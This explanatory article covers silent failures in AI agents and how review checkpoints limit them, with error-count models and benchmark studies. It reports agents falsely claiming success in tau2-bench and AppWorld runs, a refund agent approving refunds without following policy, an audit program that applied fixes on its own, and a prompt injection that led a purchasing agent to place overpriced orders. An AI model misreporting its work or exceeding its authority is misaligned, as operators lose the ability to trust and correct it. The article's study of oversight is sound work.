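# Silent failure at scale in AI agents, and what checkpoints do about it

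## What is a silent failure, and what is a checkpoint?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. Companies use agents to answer customers, update databases, approve refunds and place orders, often with nobody checking the individual steps. A silent failure is a wrong action or result that raises no error or alert, so the system appears to work normally while the damage grows. The term here covers only unintended errors, not cases where an agent works against its operator. The agent may repeat the mistake on every similar case until somebody notices. A checkpoint is a point at which the agent's work stops until a person or an automatic check has reviewed it.

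For example, a drinks manufacturer's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. This account comes from DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, which took it from a report by the American broadcaster CNBC. It doesn't name the company or explain why an unfamiliar label led to more production. One guess is that the system left the drinks it could not recognise out of its stock count and so registered a shortage.

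In the same report, Noe Ramos, vice-president of AI operations at the contract-software company Agiloft, said that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale, with small errors adding up over time. The phrase "silent failure at scale" summarizes her remark. Suja Viswesan, who runs cybersecurity software at IBM, described another case, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds on its own without following the refund policy. She attributed this to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not to a technical defect.

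### Agents, actions and the two kinds of failure

A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To make an agent, engineers surround it with software called a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a harness runs: the model receives a description of the current state, decides on an action, executes it through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. The harness also limits the number of steps, the cost and the running time. These limits stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, but they don't stop one from placing a wrong order on its third step, well within its budget.

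An action here is a single step that affects something outside the model, such as writing a file, running a command or calling another program over a network. Computer Weekly mentions updating customer databases and processing payments. A task usually takes several actions. Searching and reading change nothing by themselves, but a misreading can lead to a wrong action later.

A loud failure is obvious when it happens, for example because the system crashes or shows an error message. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* says that older software would return an error or do nothing when it could not interpret a request, whereas an AI system tends to guess. The ordering system that McDonald's tried at its drive-through windows acted on its interpretation of an order without asking customers to repeat themselves. The same article describes a case at Starbucks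 that resembles the drinks case. Starbucks spent nine months rolling out a tool that it hoped would fix product shortages, then withdrew it after workers complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes failed to recognise other merchandise.

Ordinary program logic can also hide a failure, though, so the contrast between old software and new is too neat. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares several ways of handling a tool that stops working in the middle of a task. The paper's own router searches for another path through the available tools. It logs the change if it finds one and passes the problem to the language model if none exists, so a record remains either way. The paper also tested a workflow built with LangGraph, a library in which developers lay out an agent's steps as a graph. In 3 of 19 test scenarios, several tools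 failed in a combination the workflow was not designed to handle, and it skipped the affected step, logged no warning and ran to completion with output that looked normal. The benchmark is small and comes from the designers of the competing router, so it is weak evidence of how often LangGraph fails this way in general, but it does show how a step can be skipped without any warning. Only a comparison of the work done with the work required would have exposed the missing step.

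A failure can be silent in practice even when it leaves a trace, if nobody who could act on the trace sees it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates himself. It includes only incidents with a "silent phase", a period in which the system was failing or had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. In one incident, a component could not find a file it needed and fell back to a cruder mode of working. It recorded this in its log, but nobody read the entry. An agent can also help hide a failure by reporting that a task is done when the records show otherwise, which is known as false success.

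### Gray failure

Cloud engineers faced a version of this problem years before language-model agents came into use. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They reported that most cloud incidents they had dealt with began with a component that kept running but ran badly, rather than with a clean crash. The component might drop some network packets, for instance, or slow down under load, while the failure-detection software reported no problem.

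They define gray failure as a system appearing unhealthy to at least one of its users, which may be applications or people, while appearing healthy to its own observer. The observer is the part of the system that gathers information about its health, and any recovery depends on what it finds. The system can appear healthy or unhealthy in each view, which gives four combinations.

| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds a fault |
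|---|---|---|
| **Users notice no problem** | Normal working, or a fault too slight to notice | Early warning: repair can start before users suffer |
| **Users notice a problem** | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts | Crash or other open failure: repair starts |

The standard example involves a heartbeat, a small signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the part of a server that handles requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the detector counts the server as healthy while customers get no service. In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their connection to the outside network. The software managing them still received heartbeats over an internal route, so nothing was done until a customer complained.

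Scale makes a single quiet fault more harmful. Suppose a data centre has *n* central switches, one of them silently drops packets, and each customer request fans out to *m* servers over randomly chosen routes. The probability that a request passes through the bad switch at least once is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With four switches and ten servers, that is about 94 per cent, so one faulty switch can slow nearly every request. If the switch had crashed instead, the network would have routed traffic around it.

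Agents partly fit this scheme. A monitor that checks whether the agent is running, whether its tools respond and whether its tasks finish corresponds to the heartbeat detector, and a customer with a wrong invoice corresponds to the user. But gray failure in a cloud often gets worse until something visibly breaks, as when a program slowly uses up a machine's memory. An agent's stream of wrong but valid orders may never cause such a visible failure.

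The definition also assumes that the user notices the failure. Wu argues that language models undermine this assumption because they can turn an internal error into fluent, believable and false output, which he calls "fail-plausible" behaviour. The person reading the output then doesn't notice the problem either. Such a case belongs in the top left cell of the table, where neither side reports a problem, so silent failure is a wider category than gray failure.

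Huang and colleagues recommended that observers measure something close to what users experience, instead of only checking whether components are up. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, applies a similar idea to the same kind of agent system. An automatic observer reads the agent's output once a day and looks for false accounts that a human reader would eventually recognise. The observer is not allowed to change anything. An earlier audit program in the same system had applied fixes by itself and caused three incidents.

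### Two ways in which an error multiplies

An early mistake can spoil the later steps of the same task. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug stored a web server's error page among the material an agent kept for its news digests. The language model handling the next step received the error text instead of news and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (the company hosts AI models). The system sent this to the user as a routine digest. No detector fired and every test passed. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, about 82 per cent of tasks come out entirely right.

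The other way is repetition across many tasks. The tasks may be short and have nothing in common except the agent that performs them, and the agent makes the same mistake in all of them. The cause is a systematic fault, a single fault that makes the agent err in the same way on every case of a certain kind. If an agent misreads a refund rule, for example, the error affects every customer to whom the rule applies and no one else. Random slips are scattered over the work, and a second attempt at the same case may well succeed, but a systematic fault produces the same wrong answer again, and people can mistake that consistency for reliability.

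The two can also combine. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure data server that had almost run out of capacity. Because of a reporting bug, the program that assigned data to servers did not detect the shortage and kept sending new data there. The server crashed, restarted, received more data and crashed again. Every crash was loud, but each looked like an ordinary one that a restart would fix, and the cause stayed hidden. Eventually a detector took the server out of service, which pushed its load onto the remaining servers and set off a cascade of similar failures.

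When an agent repeats an error, the number of wrong actions depends largely on the detection delay, which is the time, or the number of actions, between the first wrong action and its discovery. An agent that sends one wrong invoice a minute and goes unnoticed for three hours has a detection delay of three hours, or 180 actions if it does nothing else. Counting actions is often more useful, because a fast agent can do in minutes what would take an office a week. The number of wrong actions also depends on how much work the agent does between reviews.

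### Where a checkpoint can sit

In its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to define significant checkpoints in an agent's workflow that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* dates the framework's launch to 22 January 2026 and describes it as the first in the world specifically for AI agents. A checkpoint in the broader sense can also use an automatic check, such as a program that compares the total of an order with the stock in the warehouse.

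*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review process in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Zhou and colleagues find three common patterns for where the pause occurs.

**Approval before an action.** The agent proposes an action and waits for approval. This is the only pattern that can stop the first wrong action. When every action or every task needs approval, the arrangement is called task-by-task gating, but many designs require approval only for some actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers: the agent carries out safe and reversible actions freely, notifies the user of recoverable ones and leaves time to undo them, and waits for explicit approval before anything irreversible or high-stakes, such as deleting data or sending money. The middle tier is not a checkpoint,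 because the agent does not stop, and it protects the user only if somebody reads the notice in time. The guide puts sending an email in that tier, though nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it.

**Inspection after an action.** A reviewer examines the results of the agent's action before the agent commits them or continues. In batch operation, the agent carries out many actions between reviews, and each inspection covers the whole batch. Inspection can't prevent the first error, but it can limit the number that follow. It also lets the reviewer see the outcome, which approval in advance does not. For example, a reviewer might find nothing odd about one production order before the holidays, but would be more likely to notice a warehouse full of unsold drinks.

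**A stop when a trigger fires.** The agent runs on its own until a rule stops it. Zhou and colleagues give sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers, and *Agent-Native Applications* adds unusual behaviour and rising cost. A trigger works only if the failure produces the signal it is set to detect. A rule based on tool errors won't catch a failure in which every tool worked, and a confidence threshold won't catch one in which the model is confident but wrong. A novel-situation trigger is meant to stop the agent when an input or situation, such as the holiday labels, is unlike those it has handled before.

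Some designs mix these patterns. In the workflow from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent asks the user about an unresolved choice with serious consequences before starting the work that depends on it. Before reporting back, the agent does one kind of review if a tool has failed and another if the session has passed 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution, a threshold that users can change. The second review doesn't require a sign of trouble, so it also covers work that has failed silently. But the agent conducts both reviews itself, so a misunderstanding that led to errors in the work may also affect the review.

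Wherever the checkpoint sits, its value depends on the catch rate, which is the probability that a reviewer who looks at a wrong action recognises it as wrong. If a reviewer sees ten wrong refunds and rejects seven, the catch rate for those refunds is 70 per cent. The rate does not count wrong refunds that nobody reviewed. A checkpoint can therefore fail either because a wrong action never reaches a reviewer or because the reviewer lets it through.

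### The other kind of checkpoint

Software engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a program's state. If the program crashes, it can load the copy and continue from there instead of starting again. The two meanings are easy to confuse in agent systems, because an agent that waits overnight for a manager's approval may need a saved state to resume in the morning. A product that advertises checkpoints may offer only saved states.

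A saved state protects against loud failure. Suppose an agent has 500 invoices to send and crashes after the 300th. With a saved state, it resumes at number 301, and no customer gets the same bill twice. But if the agent has been applying the wrong tax rate since the first invoice, that error doesn't cause a crash or prompt anyone to load the saved state. If the agent crashes for some other reason, it will resume at number 301 with the same wrong rate. Once someone discovers the error, an old copy may help restore the agent's own files, but 300 customers will still have the wrong bill.

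## How many wrong actions get through under gating and under batch operation?

The number of customers who get a wrong bill in a case like this depends on how many invoices the fault affects, how much of the work somebody reviews and how likely the reviewer is to recognise an error. A small model can illustrate this with numbers. The arithmetic is this reference's own, not a published result, and the inputs are round figures.

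Suppose an agent sends 1,000 invoices a day. Then a systematic fault appears, for instance because a tax rule changes and the agent keeps applying the old one. From then on, the share *q* of invoices that the rule applies to is wrong. A reviewer who looks at a wrong invoice recognises the error with probability *d*, the catch rate. As soon as the reviewer recognises one, the operator stops the agent and repairs the fault. Until then, the fault remains and no customer complains.

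*An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) describes a production process that shifts off target at a random moment. Only an inspection can reveal the shift, and the process doesn't correct itself. A silent systematic fault in an agent has the same two properties.

### Approving every invoice

Under task-by-task gating, the reviewer sees each invoice before it goes out. Every wrong invoice has a probability *d* of ending the run and a probability 1 − *d* of slipping through. The expected number that slip through before the first catch is

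(1 − d)/d

With a catch rate of 0.9, an average of 0.11 wrong invoices get through before the reviewer catches one. In nine cases out of ten, the reviewer blocks the first wrong invoice and no customer sees the fault.

The share *q* doesn't appear in the formula. The reviewer takes longer to catch a rarer fault, on average about 556 invoices at *q* = 0.2 per cent, compared with about 22 at *q* = 5 per cent. But the extra invoices are correct, so the harm is the same.

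The number of wrong invoices that get through depends heavily on the catch rate. On average, one gets through at a catch rate of 0.5, and about six get through at 0.136, a rate measured in one experiment.

### Reviewing a sample at the end of the day

Now suppose the agent sends the whole day's batch of *B* = 1,000 invoices, and in the evening the reviewer looks at *m* = 20 of the latest ones. An invoice in the sample gives the fault away only if it is wrong and the reviewer recognises it, which has probability *qd*. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

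D = 1 − (1 − qd)^m

With *q* = 5 per cent and *d* = 0.9, *qd* is 0.045 and *D* is about 60 per cent, so the reviewer needs an average of 1/*D*, or about 1.66, evening reviews. Deeb and Hryniewicz give the same expression for factory samples.

The fault begins, on average, halfway through a batch, so the first faulty batch contains only half the usual number of wrong invoices. The expected total before discovery is about

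qB(1/D − 1/2)

which comes to 50 × 1.16, or about 58 wrong invoices. If the reviewer picks the 20 from the whole day instead of from the latest work, some of the first sample will date from before the fault began. The total then rises to about 79.

Sampling lets through about 58 wrong invoices, while gating lets through 0.11. Sampling also takes only 20 reviews a day instead of 1,000. At two minutes per review, that is 40 minutes of work instead of 33 hours, which would occupy four to five full-time employees. With the poor catch rate of 0.136, the number of wrong invoices that get through rises from 0.11 to about 6 under gating and from 58 to about 367 under sampling.

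The timing of reviews matters as well as their number. If the reviewer checks all 1,000 invoices only after they have gone out, the work is the same as under gating and the first review will almost certainly reveal the fault, but by then customers already have about 25 wrong invoices. Spreading the 20 reviews over the day, so that the reviewer checks every fiftieth invoice as it leaves, makes little difference. About 56 wrong invoices still get out, compared with 58 when the reviews wait until evening, because most of the wrong invoices are among the 98 per cent that nobody checks.

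### Why a rare fault can do as much damage as a common one

In this model, a fault that affects 1 invoice in 500 does no less damage than one that affects 1 in 20. The table shows the result for the same sample of 20 a day and a catch rate of 0.9.

| Share of invoices that are wrong | Chance that one evening's sample reveals the fault | Wrong invoices before discovery | Days of faulty work before discovery |
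|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 56 | 28 |
| 1% | 17% | 55 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 60% | 58 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 98% | 104 | 0.5 |
| 100% | almost 100% | 500 | 0.5 |

The reviewer looks at 2 per cent of the invoices and recognises 90 per cent of the wrong ones among them, so each wrong invoice has a 1.8 per cent chance of revealing the fault. On average, it takes 1/0.018, or about 56, wrong invoices to reveal it. When *q* is small, *D* is close to *mqd*, and the total number of wrong invoices is roughly B/(md). The share *q* cancels out because a rarer fault produces fewer wrong invoices per day but goes undetected for more days.

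The approximation does not hold for common faults. The reviewer finds these at the first opportunity, but half a day's wrong invoices have gone out by then. More reviewing in the evening can't reduce that number, but a shorter batch can, which is one reason to start a job with a small batch.

The same number of wrong invoices can cause different amounts of harm. By the time a fault has run for 28 days, some customers will have already paid, and some may have filed a tax return using the wrong figures. Some faults also run much longer than average, and about one in nine of these rare faults would go undetected through 60 evening reviews.

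A larger sample helps, but the required size grows quickly as faults get rarer. The reviewer needs to check roughly 3/(qd) invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fault in one evening. That is 66 invoices for a fault that affects 5 per cent of the work, and about 1,660 for one that affects 0.2 per cent, which is more than the agent sends in a day. Clean samples are therefore weak evidence that all is well. After 20 days without a finding, the reviewer has checked 400 invoices and can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a fault that has affected more than about 0.8 per cent of the work throughout.

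Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) do a similar calculation for audits in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint. In their example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficient one with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a particular deficient control is then 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three. They conclude that raising the catch rate, or choosing better which controls to inspect, does more than adding auditors.

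Choosing better which invoices to review can also make a large difference. Suppose the rare fault affects only foreign-currency invoices, and that there are two of these a day. A reviewer who always checks both will usually find the fault on the first evening, after about one wrong invoice instead of 56. This takes two reviews a day, but somebody has to think of checking foreign-currency invoices before any have gone wrong.

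### Holding the batch until the review is over

The calculation so far assumes that the invoices go out before the review. The agent could instead prepare the batch and hold it. If the evening's sample reveals the fault, the operator discards the batch before any customer receives it. Wrong invoices get out only when a sample misses the fault, so the expected total is multiplied by 1 − *D*.

For the fault that affects 5 per cent of invoices, this cuts the total from 58 to about 23. It works best against common faults. For a fault that affects 20 per cent of invoices, the total falls from 104 to about 2. It has almost no effect on the fault that affects 0.2 per cent, because a sample of 20 misses that fault on 96 evenings out of 100 and the batch goes out anyway.

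Holding also delays every correct invoice until the evening. A company can accept that delay for invoices, but not for an agent's replies to customers' questions.

### Errors without a common cause

Checking a small sample can end a systematic fault because one discovery leads to a repair that protects all later cases, but random slips have no common cause to repair. Suppose the agent makes 50 unrelated errors a day, such as a wrong digit or a wrong address. The evening sample contains one of them on average, and the reviewer corrects it nine times out of ten. The other 49 stay in the invoices customers received, and the agent makes 50 more the next day. Stopping the agent after a discovery doesn't help, because the next thousand invoices would contain just as many errors.

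Gating stops random slips in proportion to its catch rate, blocking 45 of the 50 and letting 5 through every day the agent runs. Sampling does give the operator an estimate of the error rate in this case, which they can use to judge whether the agent is good enough for the job.

A reviewer who finds a wrong invoice may mistake a systematic fault for a one-off slip, correct that invoice and let the agent carry on. Suppose only half of the recognised errors lead anyone to look for a cause. Under gating, the expected number of wrong invoices that get out rises only from 0.11 to 0.22, because the reviewer still blocks each one she recognises. Under sampling, it rises from 58 to about 112, so a batch reviewer needs time to investigate errors as well as to read invoices.

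### Reviewers with a blind spot

The formula (1 − d)/d applies if a reviewer who misses one wrong invoice has the same chance of recognising the next. That is a reasonable assumption if she misses errors through haste or distraction, but it fails if she can't recognise the error at all, perhaps because she works from the same outdated tax table as the agent.

Suppose a reviewer recognises every error of nine types and no error of a tenth. If all ten types of fault are equally likely, her average catch rate is still 0.9. Gating now stops every wrong invoice from the first nine types, but it lets through all 50 a day from the tenth until somebody else notices. If a customer complains after 30 days, 1,500 wrong invoices have gone out with the reviewer's approval. Averaged over the ten types, that is 150 per fault instead of 0.11.

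An average catch rate is therefore not enough to predict how well a gate will work. It also matters whether the misses are spread over all errors or concentrated in a few kinds. Less extreme differences in catch rate also let more wrong invoices through. If half the faults have a catch rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.1, the average rate is about 0.55. If every fault had that average rate, about 0.8 wrong invoices would get through per fault. The true average is 4.5, nearly all of it from the faults that are hard to see.

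Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they share the blind spot. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but if both use the same outdated table, they will miss the same errors. Darapaneni and colleagues say that the miss rates of layers of defence against attacks on AI systems can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. The same condition applies to their audit example, where the 69 per cent over three years assumes that the auditor has an independent chance of recognising the deficiency each time.

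### How far apart should reviews be?

The batch size of 1,000 was arbitrary. A larger batch saves reviewing effort but lets a fault cause more wrong actions before anyone looks, so some intermediate size should be best. To find it, we need three more quantities: the effort *c* of one review, the chance *λ* that a new fault begins at any given action, and the harm *h* from one wrong action. We assume for now that a review always detects a fault if there is one.

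Reviewing costs c/B per action. A new fault begins halfway through a batch on average and produces qB/2 wrong actions before the review, so faults cost λqhB/2 per action. The total is

c/B + λqhB/2

The first term falls as *B* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/B² + λqh/2, to zero gives the best batch size:

B* = √(2c/(λqh))

Suppose a review costs $50, a fault begins once in every 20,000 invoices (every 20 days), 5 per cent of invoices are then wrong, and each wrong invoice costs $40 to correct. The best batch size is 1,000 invoices. If each wrong invoice costs $4,000 instead, the best batch size is 100. Reviews need to be only ten times as frequent when errors cost a hundred times as much, because the best batch size is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per error.

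The square root also reduces the effect of errors in *λ*, which nobody is likely to know precisely. An estimate that is four times too high makes the batches only half as long as they should be. In the $40 example, reviews and faults each cost 5 cents per invoice at the best batch size, or 10 cents in all. Batches half or twice as long raise the total to 12.5 cents.

The rate of new faults may also change over time. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart*, a 1986 Virginia Polytechnic Institute thesis on factory quality control, used a 1956 economic model to relate the best sampling interval to the current rate of disturbances, and proposed a procedure for switching the interval. The same logic suggests reviewing an agent more often after an update to its model or instructions, if faults are more likely to begin then.

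### When a review can miss the fault

A sample of 20 invoices doesn't meet the assumption that each review detects the fault. If a review succeeds only with probability *D*, the fault produces qB(1/D − 1/2) wrong actions instead of qB/2, and the best batch size becomes

B* = √(c/(λqh(1/D − 1/2)))

With *D* at 60 per cent, the best size in the $40 example falls from 1,000 to about 660. Deeb and Hryniewicz's approximate formula for factories reduces to the same expression if you leave out false alarms and assume a long production run.

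The correction is much larger for rare faults. If only 0.2 per cent of invoices are wrong, the simple formula gives batches of 5,000 because such a fault does little harm per day, but a sample of 20 would rarely include a wrong invoice. The corrected formula gives about 670, nearly the same as for the more common fault, because the number of wrong invoices before discovery again depends on the share of work the reviewer effectively inspects and not on *q*.

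Deeb and Hryniewicz also include false alarms, which the invoice model ignores. Each inspection can then lead to a pointless investigation, which is a reason to inspect less often. In their tables, raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent lengthens the best interval between inspections by about a sixth if an inspection costs a tenth as much as investigating a false alarm, but by only about 2 per cent if the two cost the same. The tables otherwise follow the square root closely. When the benefit of ending a fault rises fiftyfold, the best interval shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02 of the average time until a fault begins. This is a little over sevenfold, close to the square root of 50, which is about 7.1.

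At $50 for 20 invoices, reviewing one invoice costs $2.50. Over the 20,000 invoices between one fault and the next, gating costs $50,000 and a daily sample costs $1,000. The extra $49,000 prevents about 58 wrong invoices, or roughly $850 for each. That is too expensive if a wrong invoice costs $40. Even if a wrong invoice costs $4,000, gating costs more than reviewing a sample of 20 after every 100 invoices instead of every 1,000. The more frequent sampling costs about $35,000 per fault, including the harm from the wrong invoices that get through. This comparison covers only the systematic fault, though, and gating would also block most random slips.

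### The same formula for saved states

Computer engineers derived a formula of this form for the other kind of checkpoint, the saved copy of a program's state. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), worked out how often a long computing job should save its state when the machine fails at random. Saving more often takes up machine time but reduces the work lost in a failure. If a save takes time *S* and the average time between failures is *F*, the best interval between saves is √(2SF). On an IBM machine Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came just under 15 hours apart on average, which gives an interval of about 21 minutes.

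Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) rederive the formula in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. With an interval *T*, the program makes *F/T* saves between failures, each taking time *S*, and a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. Adding a fixed restart time, the total loss per failure is *SF/T* + *T*/2 + restart time, which is smallest at Young's interval. The save time corresponds to the review cost, and the work lost in a failure to the harm from wrong actions. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), a fault falls half an interval after the last save, on average, for every probability distribution of failure times.

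Young assumed, however, that a failure shows signs almost as soon as it occurs. His formula therefore applies to loud failures, whereas a reviewer of an agent's work first has to find the fault.

Later work on computer errors that surface late gives conflicting advice. Saxena and colleagues consider a system where failures are an hour apart and each save takes one second, for which Young's formula gives an interval of 1.4 minutes between saves. If errors take two minutes to surface, they put the best interval slightly above two minutes. They also advise keeping more than one saved copy, because the newest may already contain the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation as long as the time between errors is much longer than the delay before they surface.

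The 2013 result is more convincing because an error that takes two minutes to surface spoils two minutes of work however often the program saves. This adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't change the best interval. In Saxena and colleagues' equation, the loss from the delay drops to zero once the interval is longer than the delay, which makes longer intervals look better than they are. The same reasoning applies to agents. If the operator always needs another day to stop the agent after discovering an error, 50 more wrong invoices go out each time, but the best spacing of reviews stays the same.

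*Checkpointing strategies with prediction windows* (2013) considers software that predicts a share *r* of failures in advance. If false predictions waste little time and failures are rare, the best interval between saves grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r), because regular saves need to cover only the failures the software misses. For an agent, the counterpart would be an automatic monitor that catches some faults as soon as they begin. A monitor that caught three quarters of them would double the best batch size, from 1,000 invoices to 2,000 in the first example. The operator would need to know what share the monitor catches, which is hard to estimate because missed faults are hard to count.

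### When errors spread through unreviewed work

In the invoice model, a fault repeats but its errors don't affect one another. A wrong action can also lead to further ones. For instance, an unpaid wrong invoice might trigger a reminder and then a block on the customer's account. Darapaneni and colleagues model this in a preprint dated October 2026, and call it the cost of delegation.

They let *a* be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, and *c_r* the cost of reviewing one action. The expected harm from an unreviewed action, averaged over right and wrong ones, is *H* (the preprint uses a small *h*, which here already stands for the harm from a wrong action). The harm grows as more of the surrounding work goes unreviewed, at a rate *β*. The expected cost per action is then

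T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + Ha(1 + βa)

If *β* is zero, errors don't spread, and the cheapest choice is always an extreme. One should review everything if *H* exceeds *c_r* and nothing if it doesn't. If *β* is positive, each further step towards autonomy costs more than the last, so the cheapest choice can lie in between. The derivative is −c_r + H + 2βHa, and setting it to zero gives

a* = (c_r − H)/(2βH)

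This agrees with the preprint's formula, but the discussion around the formula contains two mistakes. One is in the example with *β* = 1.5 and an agent whose harm per action is "a third" of the review cost. The preprint gives the best unreviewed share as 0.78, so that people review about a fifth of actions. The formula gives 0.67, so they should review a third. A ratio of 0.3 would give 0.78.

Full autonomy can have the lowest cost even when errors spread. The formula gives a share above 1 whenever H/c_r is below 1/(1 + 2β), and in that range reviewing nothing costs least. For *β* = 1.5, this happens when H is below a quarter of the review cost. Just above that threshold, partial review has only a modest advantage. At a ratio of one third, the cost per action is 1.00 times *c_r* with full review, 0.83 with no review and 0.78 with the best mixture.

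The model also assumes that a review prevents all the harm from the reviewed action. If a review prevents only a share *d* of that harm, and the errors it misses don't spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed becomes (c_r − dH)/(2βH). In the same example, a catch rate of 0.5 raises this share from 67 to 83 per cent. If the agent is to run at all, it is therefore better to review fewer actions when the reviewer is poor, because each review costs the same but prevents less harm.

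Darapaneni and colleagues present the formula as a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, record which ones people reviewed and which caused harm, and estimate the parameters from the log. They also expect the answer to differ between classes of action. The law may require review of some decisions whatever it costs, and the number of available reviewers limits how many others can be reviewed. If the formula calls for 333 reviews a day and the staff can manage 100, the company has to hire more reviewers or accept the additional harm.

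The delegation model has a further limitation that matters more for silent failures. It assumes that a review protects the action under review and reduces the spread of errors, but teaches the operator nothing about later actions. In the preprint's own example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's offers as unavailable, and then places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. (Because the instruction was planted, this is not an unintended error, but the repetition works in the same way.) Suppose a person had reviewed a random quarter of the orders in advance and recognised every bad one. Under the delegation model, ignoring any effect on the spread of errors, those reviews would prevent ten of the forty orders. But the first bad order to reach the reviewer would have exposed the problem, after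 about three had gone through.

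## How often do AI agents fail without saying so, and can monitors tell?

The easiest clue to which of an agent's cases went wrong is the agent's own report. If agents always reported their failures, a reviewer with time for only a few cases could read those first and skip most of the others. Several experiments from 2026 compared what agents reported with what they had done. Nearly all used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with known correct outcomes.

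### Customer-service agents that claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task requires. The two matched in 8,146 runs, and the other 1,730 counted as failures.

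Advani sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message, using two lists of phrases. The first list, which included "successfully" and "all set", indicated a claim of success. The second, which included "I cannot" and offers to transfer the customer to a human, indicated an admission of failure. A run counted as a false success if its last message matched only the first list, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. A person also classified 200 of the unambiguous runs and agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5 per cent of them.

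This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. The percentages in the table are shares of the failed runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes make up about 10 per cent of all runs in airline and retail and 0.4 per cent in telecom. Across models, they ranged from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but a model with a high share can still mislead few customers if it seldom fails. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts. In its false successes, it tended to argue there that the action must have worked, without checking.

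The phrase lists don't check whether the agent's claim is true. Suppose an agent returns the wrong item and truthfully writes that the return has been submitted. The run counts as a false success because the final state is wrong and the message sounds successful. This is a silent failure even though the message is true, and a monitor that only checks whether a return exists would miss it.

Advani suggests that the rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. If the agent claims to have fixed a phone connection, for example, the customer can look at the phone and reply that it still doesn't work. The agent then learns of the failure before it writes its last message.

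The data can't show that this is the cause. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark, and it produced just 15 false successes. Repairing a connection also differs from issuing a refund in other ways. Agents may, for example, hand more of the difficult telecom cases to a human, and the phrase lists count a handoff as an honest failure. A better test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

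Even for airlines and shops, 10 per cent is not an estimate of how often deployed agents mislead customers, because the benchmark uses simulated customers and tasks chosen to test agents. A company might see far fewer false successes if most of its requests are routine, or more if its database is messier.

### Agents that file their own status report

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, and tests check what it changed, so the analysis doesn't depend on phrase lists. However, the models were older (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder).

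Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, so Advani excluded them. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status report, and the agents reported "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8 per cent). False success was more common among failures on easy tasks (88 per cent) than on the hardest ones (70 per cent).

The 75.8 per cent leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without writing any status. If all of those runs count as failures, the share of failures reported as successes falls to about 49 per cent. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71 per cent of those reports were false. That last figure reflects how often these older models failed, so it shouldn't be applied to current agents.

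### Successes that break the rules

A run can also end in the correct final state after the agent has broken rules or misinformed the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task. A language model then checked every run for six kinds of violation:

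- actions that broke the company's rules
- false statements about those rules
- claims about actions that didn't match what the agent had done
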